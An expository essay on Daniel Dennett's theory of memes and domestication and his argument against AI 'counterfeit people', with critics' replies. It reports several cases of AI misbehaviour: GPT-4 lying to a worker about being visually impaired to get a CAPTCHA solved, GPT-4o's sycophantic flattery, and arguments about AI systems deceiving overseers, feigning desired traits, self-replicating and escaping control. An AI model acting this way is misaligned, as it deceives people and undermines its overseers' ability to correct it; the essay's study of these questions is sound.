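# Daniel Dennett on memes, domestication and "counterfeit people" in AI

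## Dennett's theory of memes, from wild to domesticated

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who taught at Tufts University and co-directed its Center for Cognitive Studies. He wrote on consciousness, free will, religion and evolution, and from the late 1980s he defended the view that human culture evolves by natural selection, in units called memes. He set out this view most fully in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), whose last chapter discusses artificial intelligence. Machine-learning systems had begun to produce useful designs for reasons their engineers could not explain, and Dennett worried, according to the review essay *Mental Evolution* (2017), that people would become unable to comprehend what they had made. He returned to this worry in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which draws on his theory of memes to treat AI systems that pass for human as replicators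 slipping out of control, and calls for a law against making them.

### Replicators, memes and who benefits

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, with occasional changes that affect how many further copies are made. Genes are the familiar example. Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, listed what evolution by natural selection needs: a steady supply of variants, a way for them to produce copies, and differences in the number of copies that depend on each variant's features and surroundings. None of these conditions requires DNA or life. The zoologist Richard Dawkins had argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots meet these conditions, and he coined the word "meme" for them, from a Greek root for imitation, shortened to sound like "gene".

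A meme is a way of behaving, speaking or making things that people copy from one another and that can therefore evolve. In 1990 Dennett described memes as roughly ideas. By 2017 he preferred a "way of behaving (roughly)" that people can copy, remember and teach, as quoted in Ritchie (2021), *The 'thinking meme' meme*. The newer definition suits the theory better because someone can pick up an accent or a way of tying a knot without having any idea about it. Dennett set the size of a meme at the smallest stretch that people copy reliably. The notes D, F sharp and A are too short to be a meme, but the theme from the slow movement of Beethoven's Seventh Symphony is long enough.

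Dennett's clearest example of memes is words. In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, a 2013 talk, he defined them as memes that can be pronounced. In his account, a child first hears a word as only a sound, then as a slightly familiar sound, then as a sound that goes with a certain setting. The researcher Deb Roy, who recorded his own son learning to talk, found that the boy had heard a word only about five times, on average, before he tried to say it.

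The controversial part of Dennett's theory is the claim that a meme can spread without benefiting its carriers. Dennett (1998), in *Memes*, explained this with an ant that keeps climbing to the top of a blade of grass. The ant gains nothing by climbing. It climbs because a parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has invaded its brain. The worm can reproduce only in the gut of a sheep or similar animal, and an ant at the top of a blade of grass is more likely to end up there. Dennett therefore habitually asked *cui bono?*, or who benefits. For a fluke or a meme, "benefit" means only more copies, and implies no foresight.

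Biologists sort the organisms that live on or in a host by their effect on it. Mutualists help the host, commensals leave it largely unaffected, and parasites harm it. Dennett expected to find memes of every sort, with no sharp line between them. His own mild example was "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he once caught himself humming though he had never liked or chosen it. A more serious example is a conspiracy theory, which has a built-in answer to anyone who points out that the evidence is missing (the conspirators hid it, which proves how powerful they are), so it can last whether or not it is true. He did not think that most of culture works like this. People choose memes that help them more often than chance would predict, and he granted that his perspective becomes interesting only where a meme's success does not match its value to us.

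### The ladder of selection

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who were familiar to his readers, and then moved on to selection in nature. Dennett (1999) borrowed this scheme in *The Evolution of Culture*, a lecture at Oxford. In methodical selection, a breeder chooses mates to reach a goal. In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from the animals they like best, and the breed changes even though they never planned to change it. Darwin believed that the King Charles spaniel had changed a good deal in this way since the king's time. Dennett added the example of laboratory mice, whose suppliers bred them for early maturity and probably got shorter-lived mice without intending to.

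In natural selection, nobody needs to choose anything. Darwin treated the other kinds of selection as special cases of it, in which human taste is a large part of the environment. Dennett added genetic engineering, which changes genes more directly but still involves plenty of trial and error in the laboratory.

He then tried to show that culture goes through the same stages, and picked music because it looked like the hardest case. The psychologist Steven Pinker had recently said he was baffled about why music exists. Dennett's account begins with an early hominid who sits on a log and bangs it with a stick, for no reason. He finds the noise slightly better than silence, so he carries on. Others nearby join in because they have some reflex to imitate. Drumming may then spread through the whole group like a disease, even if it wastes energy and frightens off game. Less harmful versions will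 tend to replace more harmful ones because they find more healthy hosts. At this stage, the memes are evolving by natural selection, and nobody yet appreciates the drumming as music.

Some of the drummers start to hum. A few hums catch on better than others, and whoever starts them becomes the centre of attention, which feels good. Dennett compared the hummer who varies pitch and tempo for pleasure with a man who scratches an itch and gets virus on his fingertips. Neither thinks about what he is helping to spread, but through unconscious selection the hummer's taste now shapes what the group hums next.

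Johann Sebastian Bach is Dennett's example of methodical selection. Bach inherited musical notation, keyboard instruments and a developed theory of counterpoint. For his chorale cantatas he chose hymn tunes that congregations had hummed for generations, so they had already proved memorable. He used these tunes as breeding stock, varying and crossing them to build on their strengths.

Dennett asked whether Bach was also an engineer of memes, but did not quite answer. He played down what such engineers can achieve. Whether a tune lasts depends on its listeners, however much skill goes into making it. In 1955 the composer Leonard Bernstein reported that he and a friend, annoyed at the low standard of popular hits, had tried to write one and failed. Bernstein wished that he could hear someone accidentally whistle a tune of his, "somewhere, just once", but had to wait until *West Side Story* for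 that to happen.

Dennett called this account a Just-so Story, and it is not evidence of how music began. But it answers the complaint that a Darwinian could not explain music even in principle, because it describes how music could have started without a composer.

### Wild memes and their shepherds

Dennett ended the 1998 lecture by sorting memes according to their relationship with people. Some resemble domesticated animals, which their owners value and deliberately breed. Others are more like rats, which thrive around people who don't want them, and others are like viruses. In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), his book on religion, Dennett applied this distinction to the history of religion. Folk religion began as wild memes, which persisted without anyone deliberately looking after them. Later it acquired stewards who worked to spread and protect it.

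A meme with stewards no longer has to be catchy. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Domesticated memes* (2016), Dennett gives the multiplication table and calculus as examples. Hardly anyone enjoys them at first, and they survive because teachers, whom he calls "meme shepherds", teach them to each new generation. Everyday language has no such stewards, and he groups it with rats, squirrels, pigeons and cold viruses, all superbly adapted to living off people whether people like it or not.

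Biologists call animals such as rats and pigeons "synanthropic" because they thrive alongside humans although nobody breeds them. In his 2017 book, Dennett applies the term to words. On his account, nobody invented the first words. They settled in human brains as bacteria settled in the gut, and turned out useful often enough to stay. Much the same memes can be called "wild", because they have no keeper, or "synanthropic", because they need human company. Domesticated memes, by contrast, depend on care. Calculus would probably disappear within a few generations if schools stopped teaching it, whereas slang survives without schools.

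*Domesticated memes* traces Dennett's own use of the idea to 1998 and finds an earlier one in Westoby (1994), *The Ecology of Intentions*. Adam Westoby, a lecturer in education at Britain's Open University, was severely disabled and typed the 50,000-word draft with one finger in the last years of his life. He compared the ideas of theoretical science to sheep, bred so far from common sense that they could not survive a return to the wild, with scientists as the sheepdogs. He compared social science to hardier breeds that forage on the mountain in summer and come down for the winter. He also thought that memes domesticate people, and his practical aim was "breeding better-domesticated memes". He and Dennett never met. Westoby's brother sent the manuscript to Dennett, who issued it as a working paper of his centre, with a foreword saying that some of the brothers' memes "are now among mine".

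### How culture became partly designed

The 2017 book rests on an idea that Dennett for years called "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding why it works. According to a 2017 profile in Tufts Now, his favourite animal example was the Australian cathedral termite, whose colonies build mounds that regulate their own temperature and gases although no termite has a plan of the mound.

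People do the same more often than they think. *Mental Evolution* takes a case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In the nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in eastern Australia lived largely on flour from a tough fern, which they prepared by a long recipe. Only a few of the steps, including mixing in ash, made the flour digestible, and no cook knew which. The explanation is that some versions of the recipe worked better and more people copied them. Genes cannot explain it, because a recipe is not an instinct, and nobody could have designed it from an understanding of the chemistry.

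Dennett held that all human culture began this way and gradually changed. He called the change de-Darwinizing, a term he took from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and pictured it as movement through a cube. The three axes measure how well people understand the changes they make, how far they search with a direction in mind rather than by chance, and how much someone directs the process from above. A drift in pronunciation sits in the corner where all three are near zero. Something like Alan Turing's computer, which nobody would have paid for without drawings and a proof that it could work, sits in the opposite corner. Culture moved from the first corner towards the second because words let people question, criticise and plan. In the book, Dennett even claims that human comprehension became possible only once memes had arrived.

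Dennett thought nobody reaches the far corner of the cube. Picasso boasted that he found things without searching, and Dennett called this "baloney." He thought most of life happens somewhere in the middle, as when a chess player makes a move, sees only afterwards how good it was, and doesn't admit that luck played a part.

The blind process also keeps working on things that experts have designed. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, used E=mc² as his example. Physicists have excellent reasons for repeating the equation, but most people who wear it on a T-shirt barely know what it means. Nobody prints T-shirts with F=ma, so something outside physics must explain why E=mc² is so popular.

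Other students of cultural evolution disagreed with Dennett about whether memes were becoming more domesticated. In *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, Dennett reported on a workshop he convened at Santa Fe in May 2014. Peter Richerson, who builds mathematical models of culture, objected that places like Silicon Valley are "Darwinian pressure cookers", where engineers make marginal improvements and most of the results fail in the market. Dennett answered that this is methodical selection, in which preconceptions have already narrowed the search. Their disagreement was partly about terminology, since Dennett himself classed methodical selection as a kind of natural selection. Susan Blackmore, another defender of memes, made the more fundamental objection that technology copies more faithfully than people ever did and that automated search is starting to take over the designer's job. Dennett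 agreed that both trends were under way and left open which would prevail.

### Objections and replies

Dennett pointed to speech in reply to the objection that ideas seem to have nothing like the DNA sequences that make up genes. A language builds all its words from a small set of distinct sounds called phonemes, of which English has about 44. A listener who hears a mumbled "cat" recognizes the word and repeats it without the mumble, so errors do not accumulate. Dennett argues in the 2017 book that spoken sounds would otherwise drift too fast for selection to work on them. His *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"* (2020) adds that people can therefore pass on messages they do not fully understand. He was answering the philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk (2019), who had remarked that scientists know far more about how viruses are copied than about how words are. Dennett agreed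 but pointed out that genetics flourished for decades after Mendel before anybody knew about DNA.

The reply is convincing for words but much less so for the rest of culture, and *Mental Evolution* shows why. Dennett lets people's own sense of similarity settle whether two things are copies of the same meme. People agree about spelling but not about fashion, and where they disagree, a meme's success depends on chance rather than on its features. Chance does not produce the good design that Dennett wanted memes to explain.

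The same reviewer also complains more broadly that the theory's concepts are too loosely defined to test against evidence. Suppose someone hears a song in a café, identifies it with an app and buys it. The new copy is made from the studio recording, not from the sound in the café. The anthropologist Dan Sperber denies that such cases count as one meme copying another. Dennett accepted that they do, and at one point he described a meme simply as "a way". The definition was so wide that the reviewer found it hard to tell Dennett's position from those of theorists who reject the word "meme" altogether.

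Others were blunter. The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara, in an otherwise admiring review of the book, called the meme "an entirely fruitless concept" that neuroscience journals ignore. The biologist Jerry Coyne argued in *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017) that the theory amounts to saying that memes spread because they have properties that make them spread.

Dennett had conceded in 1990 that this sentence is a tautology. He argued that the ordinary view contains one too (people believe an idea because they find it true), and that the choice between the two views depends on the exceptions each can explain. By 2018 he had conceded more, agreeing that a science of memetics is "not something to strive for". He pointed out that nobody has founded a science of predators either, yet biologists still need the concept. This is a fair defence of a useful word, but it claims much less than the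 "proto-memetics" he had spoken of in 1998. Memes become something to ask about when studying a particular custom, and the answer may not be interesting.

The philosopher David Papineau thought that Dennett underrated people. In his review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which Coyne quotes, he complains that the book "constantly plays down the ability of agents to knowingly manage their destinies". Pinker had similarly argued that the ingenuity, beauty and truth of cultural products come from minds that invent and understand. The book has an answer in the way ordinary words change meaning. Book Summaries' outline of it gives the example of "incredible" and "terrific", which both changed from bad to good although nobody decided on the change or approved it.

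Dennett also argued that human choice and natural selection are compatible. Two anthropologists had claimed that snowmobiles could not have spread among the Cree of northern Canada by natural selection, because the Cree made sensible decisions to adopt them. Dennett replied that human decisions also led horses to multiply among Native Americans and then dwindle once cars arrived, yet horses remained subject to the ordinary rules of genetics. His logic holds, but neither this example nor the one about drifting adjectives shows how much of culture people knowingly shape, which was the issue Papineau had raised.

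The friendliest criticism came from Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent, who narrowed the theory. He started from a challenge by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who saw no reason to think that memes have purposes of a different kind from those of our genes or our minds. If she is right, the idea of selfish memes adds nothing. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) took up her challenge for one class of memes, the cultural parasites, which subvert or harm the interests of their carriers. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Boudry (2018) urged Dennett to strengthen that part of the theory above all. He also welcomed the 2017 book's account of domestication, as the blog post *Panmemetics?* (2019) notes, because it moved away from "panmemetics", his name for the wholesale view he found in Blackmore.

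Dennett agreed with nearly all of it. He disliked the label because it seemed to deny that intelligently designed memes are memes. He answered Millikan with the example of the fluke in an ant's brain, which understands nothing but which evolution has equipped to steer the ant against the ant's interests. He saw no reason why a meme could not come to do the same to people, and he praised Boudry and Hofhuis for showing how a harmful and well-designed social practice can arise with no villain behind it.

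## Whether AI systems are replicators beyond human control

Between 2017 and 2023 Dennett changed his account of why AI is dangerous. In the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he worried that people would overrate it. The learning programs of the time did remarkable things by exploiting what people had already written and translated. IBM's Watson had beaten champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not hold an ordinary conversation. People readily treat an impressive machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, and so credit it with understanding it lacks. He expected them to hand over authority to such machines too early, especially in medicine and law.

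He did not want people to refuse such machines. He asked whether a doctor who ignored a diagnostic system a hundred times more reliable than the doctor's intuition would be criminally negligent. He proposed strict liability for people who used AI to make decisions, so that they would answer for the harm whether or not anyone could prove they had been careless. Users who carried that risk would prefer systems that disclosed their limits, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. He also preferred software that makes its user stronger, like an exercise machine, to software that does the job but leaves its user as weak as before, like a bulldozer.

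That chapter presents evolution mainly as an engineering technique. The chemist Frances Arnold, for example, breeds huge populations of variant genes and keeps the ones whose proteins do what she wants. By 2023 Dennett thought that AI systems were themselves evolving and that nobody controlled their breeding.

### The argument of 2023

Dennett set out the new argument in *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, an interview with his university's news site, Tufts Now. Software copies very exactly and changes very fast, and he held that faithful copying plus mutation is enough for evolution, which has often got out of control before. Farmers control it by deciding which animals breed, and Dennett credited Darwin with the insight that control of reproduction is the key to domestication. Nobody has that control over rats, pigeons or bedbugs. People once had it over the ancestors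 of feral pigs, but feral pigs now breed freely and can be extremely destructive. He concluded that "feral synanthropic software has arrived", meaning software that people built for their own purposes but that now spreads among them without their control.

Stated this way, the argument leaves out Dennett's 1990 condition that a variant's features must affect how often it gets copied. He may have thought this too obvious to mention, since people copy some programs more than others. It is harder to tell what he thought was evolving. He began with software, but a few sentences later he was warning of "mind viruses", large-scale memes that would destroy trust in testimony and evidence. Programs, fake people and false stories spread in different ways, and different people are in a position to stop each of them.

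Dennett also drew on Susan Blackmore's idea of a third replicator, after genes and memes. Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, called these replicators "tremes", short for technological memes, and defined them as digital information that machines copy, vary and select, independently of human control. She reasoned that memes arose when animals, which are products of genes, became able to imitate, and that a third replicator could arise in the same way from computers, which are products of memes. A phone that backs up a photograph does not meet her definition, because it copies the photograph without varying it or selecting it over a rival. In 2014 Dennett had left open whether such automation would overtake deliberate design. He now told the interviewer that recent experiments had shown that it was "possible right now" for software to copy software.

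As evidence, Dennett retold a story from *The Atlantic* about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In his version, the model apparently worked out that testers were evaluating it and evaded their control. It then went online and persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be visually impaired. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published in March 2023, supports only part of this. GPT-4 did lie to the person, but during a test that the evaluators had set up, so it had not escaped from anyone. The evaluators also found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself, so the story is poor evidence that chatbots are replicating, though it is good evidence that a chatbot can pass for a person.

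### How a small advantage adds up

Dennett's argument does not need software with a will of its own, as an invented example can show. Suppose that people who use chatbots save the settings they like and pass them on. One percent of the settings in circulation make the chatbot compliment the user before every answer. People feel slightly better after using them, so in each round of copying these settings gain 10% relative to the rest. The ratio of complimenting settings to others starts at 1 to 99, and every round multiplies it by 1.1. After *n* rounds, their share of the total is

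1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 99)

That comes to about 2.5% after 10 rounds, which hardly anyone would notice, about 54% after 50, and over 99% after 100. No user set out to fill the world with flattering chatbots, and the settings have no aims. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and that nobody intervenes. In practice, people might tire of the compliments, or a company might remove them.

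According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 unintentionally made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One cause was that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports. This comes close to what Darwin called unconscious selection, because users rewarded the answers they liked, one at a time, and helped to produce a model that many of them disliked.

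But OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, which nobody can do with rats. In the invented example, the compliments also have to spread from user to user, whereas OpenAI changed a single product that 500 million people were using each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Because OpenAI controlled the product centrally, the mistake reached a vast number of people almost at once, but the company could also undo it.

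### Livestock or rats

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most developed case that AI will evolve against human interests. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He called AI systems selfish if they pursue their own interests with little regard for people, deceiving them or seeking power when that helps.

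Hendrycks argued that the evolutionary pressure on AI comes from competition. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Managers check the agents' work at first, but after months without a mistake they drop the checks to save money, and competitors who keep them fall behind. A developer who builds a considerate AI cannot prevent this, because somebody else will build a less considerate one. Hendrycks added that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

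Maarten Boudry, who had earlier limited Dennett's theory of memes to parasitic memes, answered this argument in *The Selfish Machine?* with Simon Friederich, a philosopher at Groningen. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but poodle breeding meets them too. Whether selection produces selfish creatures depends on who or what does the selecting, which those conditions don't specify. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, often by killing the ones that bit people. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in a sense broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

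They judge that AI is so far thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Variation in AI does not look very Darwinian either. Digital copying makes few errors, and engineers make large changes on purpose, often borrowing them from competitors, so lineages mix and natural selection has less effect. Most computer viruses are similarly only marginal cases of evolution, because they do not mutate, even though some spread more than others.

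Boudry and Friederich think that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI systems for killing would have domesticated them too. They also accept that competition can lead companies to outcomes that none of them wanted. But they point out that competing airlines made flying much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They admit that AI is a harder case, because it has far more uses than an aeroplane and its engineers do not understand in detail how it works. They reply to the last point that breeders succeeded without knowing anything about DNA, although some of their crops, such as potatoes, turned out poisonous.

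That answer is weaker than the rest of the paper. A breeder who cannot see inside a potato can tolerate discovering the poison by trial and error. But in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that people who can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour may miss rare, catastrophic failures.

Hendrycks's side can also object that a clever AI might realize which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain how it became selfish. For evolution to be the explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to an argument about evolution, but it does little to reassure someone worried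 about deception from another cause, which Boudry and Friederich acknowledge they have not ruled out.

Dennett discussed the paper with them in November 2023. They share his test of domestication, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without supervision and competing for resources would be a grave danger, but they dispute that this has already happened.

Even in biology, the test does not always give a clear answer. Boudry and Friederich note that many people regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. Biologists also disagree about whether control of reproduction should define domestication. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept a critic's remark that the definition Spengler uses removes the distinction between domesticated and synanthropic species. Dennett's test is still useful for AI because it directs attention to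 particular acts of copying and to whoever can prevent them.

### A company's closed model

A company that keeps a model on its own computers decides whether to run it, alter it or retire it. By Dennett's test, such a model is livestock. Users can influence these decisions, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some people had grown attached to the older model, which had a reputation for telling them what they wanted to hear, and paying customers protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Outside programmers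 could still use it through OpenAI's developer service.

This history counts a little against Boudry's later argument in *What Does AI Want?*. He argues that genes can be said to have interests because their future numbers depend on what they do, whereas a released model's future copying doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He is right about a single conversation. But GPT-4o's agreeable manner helped keep it available for another six months, so a model's effect on its users can influence how long its owner keeps it. One extension is still far from evolution, and OpenAI both granted it and later ended it.

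Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that this kind of control can last. Their April 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They object to the comparison with livestock because farmers selected for milk or wool, which did not help the animals escape, whereas AI companies select for intelligence, which might help AI systems do so. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they also warn that any imperfect control favours systems that can get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Manipulation can evolve even without intelligence, as it has in the rabies virus.

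Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them any harder to control. Chess is too easy a case, because a chess program can only play chess, while companies now want AI that can write software and act on its own. The example does show that ability is different from a wish to escape, and the biologists have not shown that breeding for ability produces that wish. Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that the biologists describe as edging towards an ecosystem. It rewrites its own coding agents and keeps the promising ones, but people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents count as promising.

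### A model that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can run and modify a copy, and they cannot recall those copies. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his colleagues object that the comparison with livestock assumes central control. They say the situation with downloadable models looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying is easy and hobbyists, customers and competitors all select for different things. A company may breed its model to be docile, and someone else may then breed it to attract attention or evade filters.

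Boudry answers that it looks like husbandry with many breeders, which was normal for most of history. Medieval farmers had no central plan for wheat, and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people. Having many owners with different tastes should also make it less likely that every lineage ends up selfish. If criminals breed a model for crime, the harm comes from the criminals' purposes.

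Boudry seems to be right on the narrow question, because a person still chooses each modification. But once a model is published, Dennett's question about who controls reproduction can be answered only for each copy, not for all the copies together. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update from everyone, whereas no one can withdraw a published model, even if every copy has an owner who controls it. People as a group may therefore be unable to stop something that each of them could stop on their own machine.

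A downloadable model would be fully feral only if it also copied itself without an owner deciding that it should. Müller and his colleagues cite tests in which AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they acknowledge that evolution did not give the systems this ability. Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases it, and he supports a ban on releasing it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has never produced a true catastrophe. He also expects tame AI to do much of the hunting for escaped systems. If a reader's comment on his essay is right, those systems may keep some of their tameness, just as feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred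 to be friendly.

### A persona that users pass on

A chatbot persona can be just a page of text that gives the chatbot a name, a manner and perhaps a history. A user can paste it into a new conversation or send it to a friend who uses a different company's model. The text is easy to copy, and people can reword it as they go. Nobody keeps a master copy or decides which versions survive. If one version happens to make users fond of it, or includes a request to pass it on, it will tend to spread for that reason, as in the compliments example.

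Of the three, this fits Dennett's description best, although "feral" is the right word only if someone first designed the persona and looked after it. Otherwise it is synanthropic, like slang. It is also an ordinary meme in that people copy it, but unlike earlier memes, it can hold a conversation with the people who might copy it. A company can still change or withdraw the model the persona runs on, but people can move the text to another model.

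*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) discusses the more speculative possibility that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them together. A user and a persona that keep each other going would be a very small example. In that case it would be hard to say which was domesticating the other, a question Westoby had already raised about ideas.

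A persona would become one of Blackmore's tremes only if machines chose which versions to keep as well as copying them. That could happen if AI agents exchanged instructions, altered them and kept the ones that brought in more work, with nobody reviewing the results, even if each agent ran on an ordinary commercial model that its maker fully controlled. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to assess the whole system around a model as well as the model's own abilities. They accept the biologists' distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but say that regulators cannot use it until there is a way to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

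## The argument for outlawing counterfeit people, and its critics

In May 2023 *The Atlantic* published Dennett's essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People". He used the term "counterfeit people" for AI systems that can pass for human beings. He called them the most dangerous artifacts in human history and wanted the law to punish their makers as it punishes people who forge money. The essay is short, and critics have had to fill in some steps of its argument.

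### The intentional stance

Dennett's argument depends on an idea he had been developing since 1971. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on knowing how matter behaves, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a thing will do what its designer meant it to do, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what a rational agent in the thing's situation ought to believe and want, and expects the thing to act accordingly.

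This is the only practical way to play against a good chess computer. People also use it on each other all day, mostly without noticing. Dennett imagined someone overhearing a Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, telling her caller to pick up a bottle of wine if he is bringing the boss to dinner. The listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate the movements of everything on the road to make the same prediction.

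Dennett also held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, a claim his critics later used against him. A thermostat only just qualifies, and a lectern doesn't, because we learn nothing new by supposing that it wants to stay put.

### The argument and the proposed law

The argument of the *Atlantic* essay has six steps:

1. People tend to treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person, and this tendency is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".
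2. With AI, anybody can now make systems that exploit the tendency and pass for human online.
3. Powerful people, companies and governments will use such systems to distract, frighten and persuade. Some of their targets will be taken in, and others will stop trusting anyone or stop paying attention.
4. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which manipulated or passive citizens cannot give.
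5. Anything that threatens democracy and freedom this seriously should be a crime.
6. So the law should forbid both making counterfeit people and "passing along" counterfeit people.

When John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, reconstructed the argument on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he had to supply the fifth step himself. That step is too broad as it stands, because partisan television may also leave voters misinformed, and few people would jail its producers. Dennett needs a reason to single out counterfeit people. His best available reason is that a ban would sacrifice little, since an AI system that admits to being AI can still do nearly all the useful work that a disguised one can.

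The third step covers both too much trust and too little. The two can occur together, since someone fooled by a fake friend may go on to suspect real ones, so including both need not be a way of being right whatever happens. Dennett also thought the damage to trust would be enormous even if people learned to expose the fakes reliably. He considered the danger worse because counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

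His demands were specific. Some of them appear in the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, a post on a news site for philosophers:

- AI systems must disclose that they are AI.
- Their output must carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that machines can recognise. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that makes many photocopiers refuse to copy them.
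- The makers of phones, computers and digital televisions must install software that detects fake messages and interrupts them with a warning.
- Anyone who disables a watermark, or passes along products without one, should face "horrific penalties".
- AI companies should be strictly liable for any misuse of their products, and of "the products of their products".
- Executives and technicians should risk spending the rest of their lives in prison, as well as paying billions in restitution.

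In 2017 he had wanted strict liability for the users of AI rather than its builders.

### Hiding that a system is AI, or making it humanlike

Dennett did not make clear whether the offence is concealing that a system is AI or making it humanlike at all. Most of the demands above concern concealment. But he also wanted people to build tools rather than colleagues. He told the BBC that making AI more human should be "a mark of shame", and in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019) he had already called humanlike touches "false advertising".

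A disclosure law would permit a companion app that has a woman's name and a warm voice and tells its user that it misses him, as long as it states on every screen that it is an AI. The law would clearly prohibit a program that posts hundreds of comments on a planning application under invented names, even if the program has hardly any personality. Dennett is most naturally read as wanting prison for people who hide that a program is an AI, and only disgrace for those who design one to seem human.

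If experts can hardly resist treating a fluent talker as a person, a label saying "AI" will not stop them, and the law Dennett proposed does not deal with the problem he started from. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, knew it was software because he was working on it. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious. They called it "their AI chatbot", so they already knew it was AI. Shevlin also argues that such beliefs are largely the result of deliberate design, because companies chose to make their systems talk and behave like people.

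Dennett had seen part of this difficulty in 2019. He expected even skilled users to "befriend" their tools now and then, however carefully designers removed the phony human touches. He also called the ability to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent" and said it reeked of racism. Disclosure requires everyone to acquire some of that talent. People would need less of it if designers removed the humanlike features, but lawmakers would then have to decide how friendly a machine may sound.

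### The comparison with money

Dennett wrote that societies have always punished counterfeiting severely, often with death, because it undermines the trust they depend on. Eric Schliesser (2023), a philosopher who had read the essay in draft, disputes this history in *Counterfeit digital persons*. He thinks forged money mainly hurt the ruler, who had to collect taxes in the same currency he used to pay salaries. Ordinary people sometimes benefited, because forged money kept trade going when gold and silver were scarce. When power passed from monarchs to parliaments in the nineteenth century, the death penalty for forgery disappeared.

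Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, pointed out that counterfeiting covered two crimes. Some forgers made coins from cheaper metal, which destroyed confidence in money. Others used the right metal but bypassed the king's mint, which deprived the king of his fee. Schliesser accepted the distinction, and it helps Dennett. An AI system that passes for human is like a coin of cheaper metal, the kind that damaged trust, because people take it for something it is not.

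Danaher uses the same distinction to question Dennett's motives. Kings often debased their own coins to pay for wars, so he suspects they punished forgers to protect their power rather than public trust. He wonders whether educated people now fear AI for a similar reason. Three studies of different kinds of work had found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most, which would erode the advantage of people with advanced degrees. Danaher counts himself among those people and admits he is speculating.

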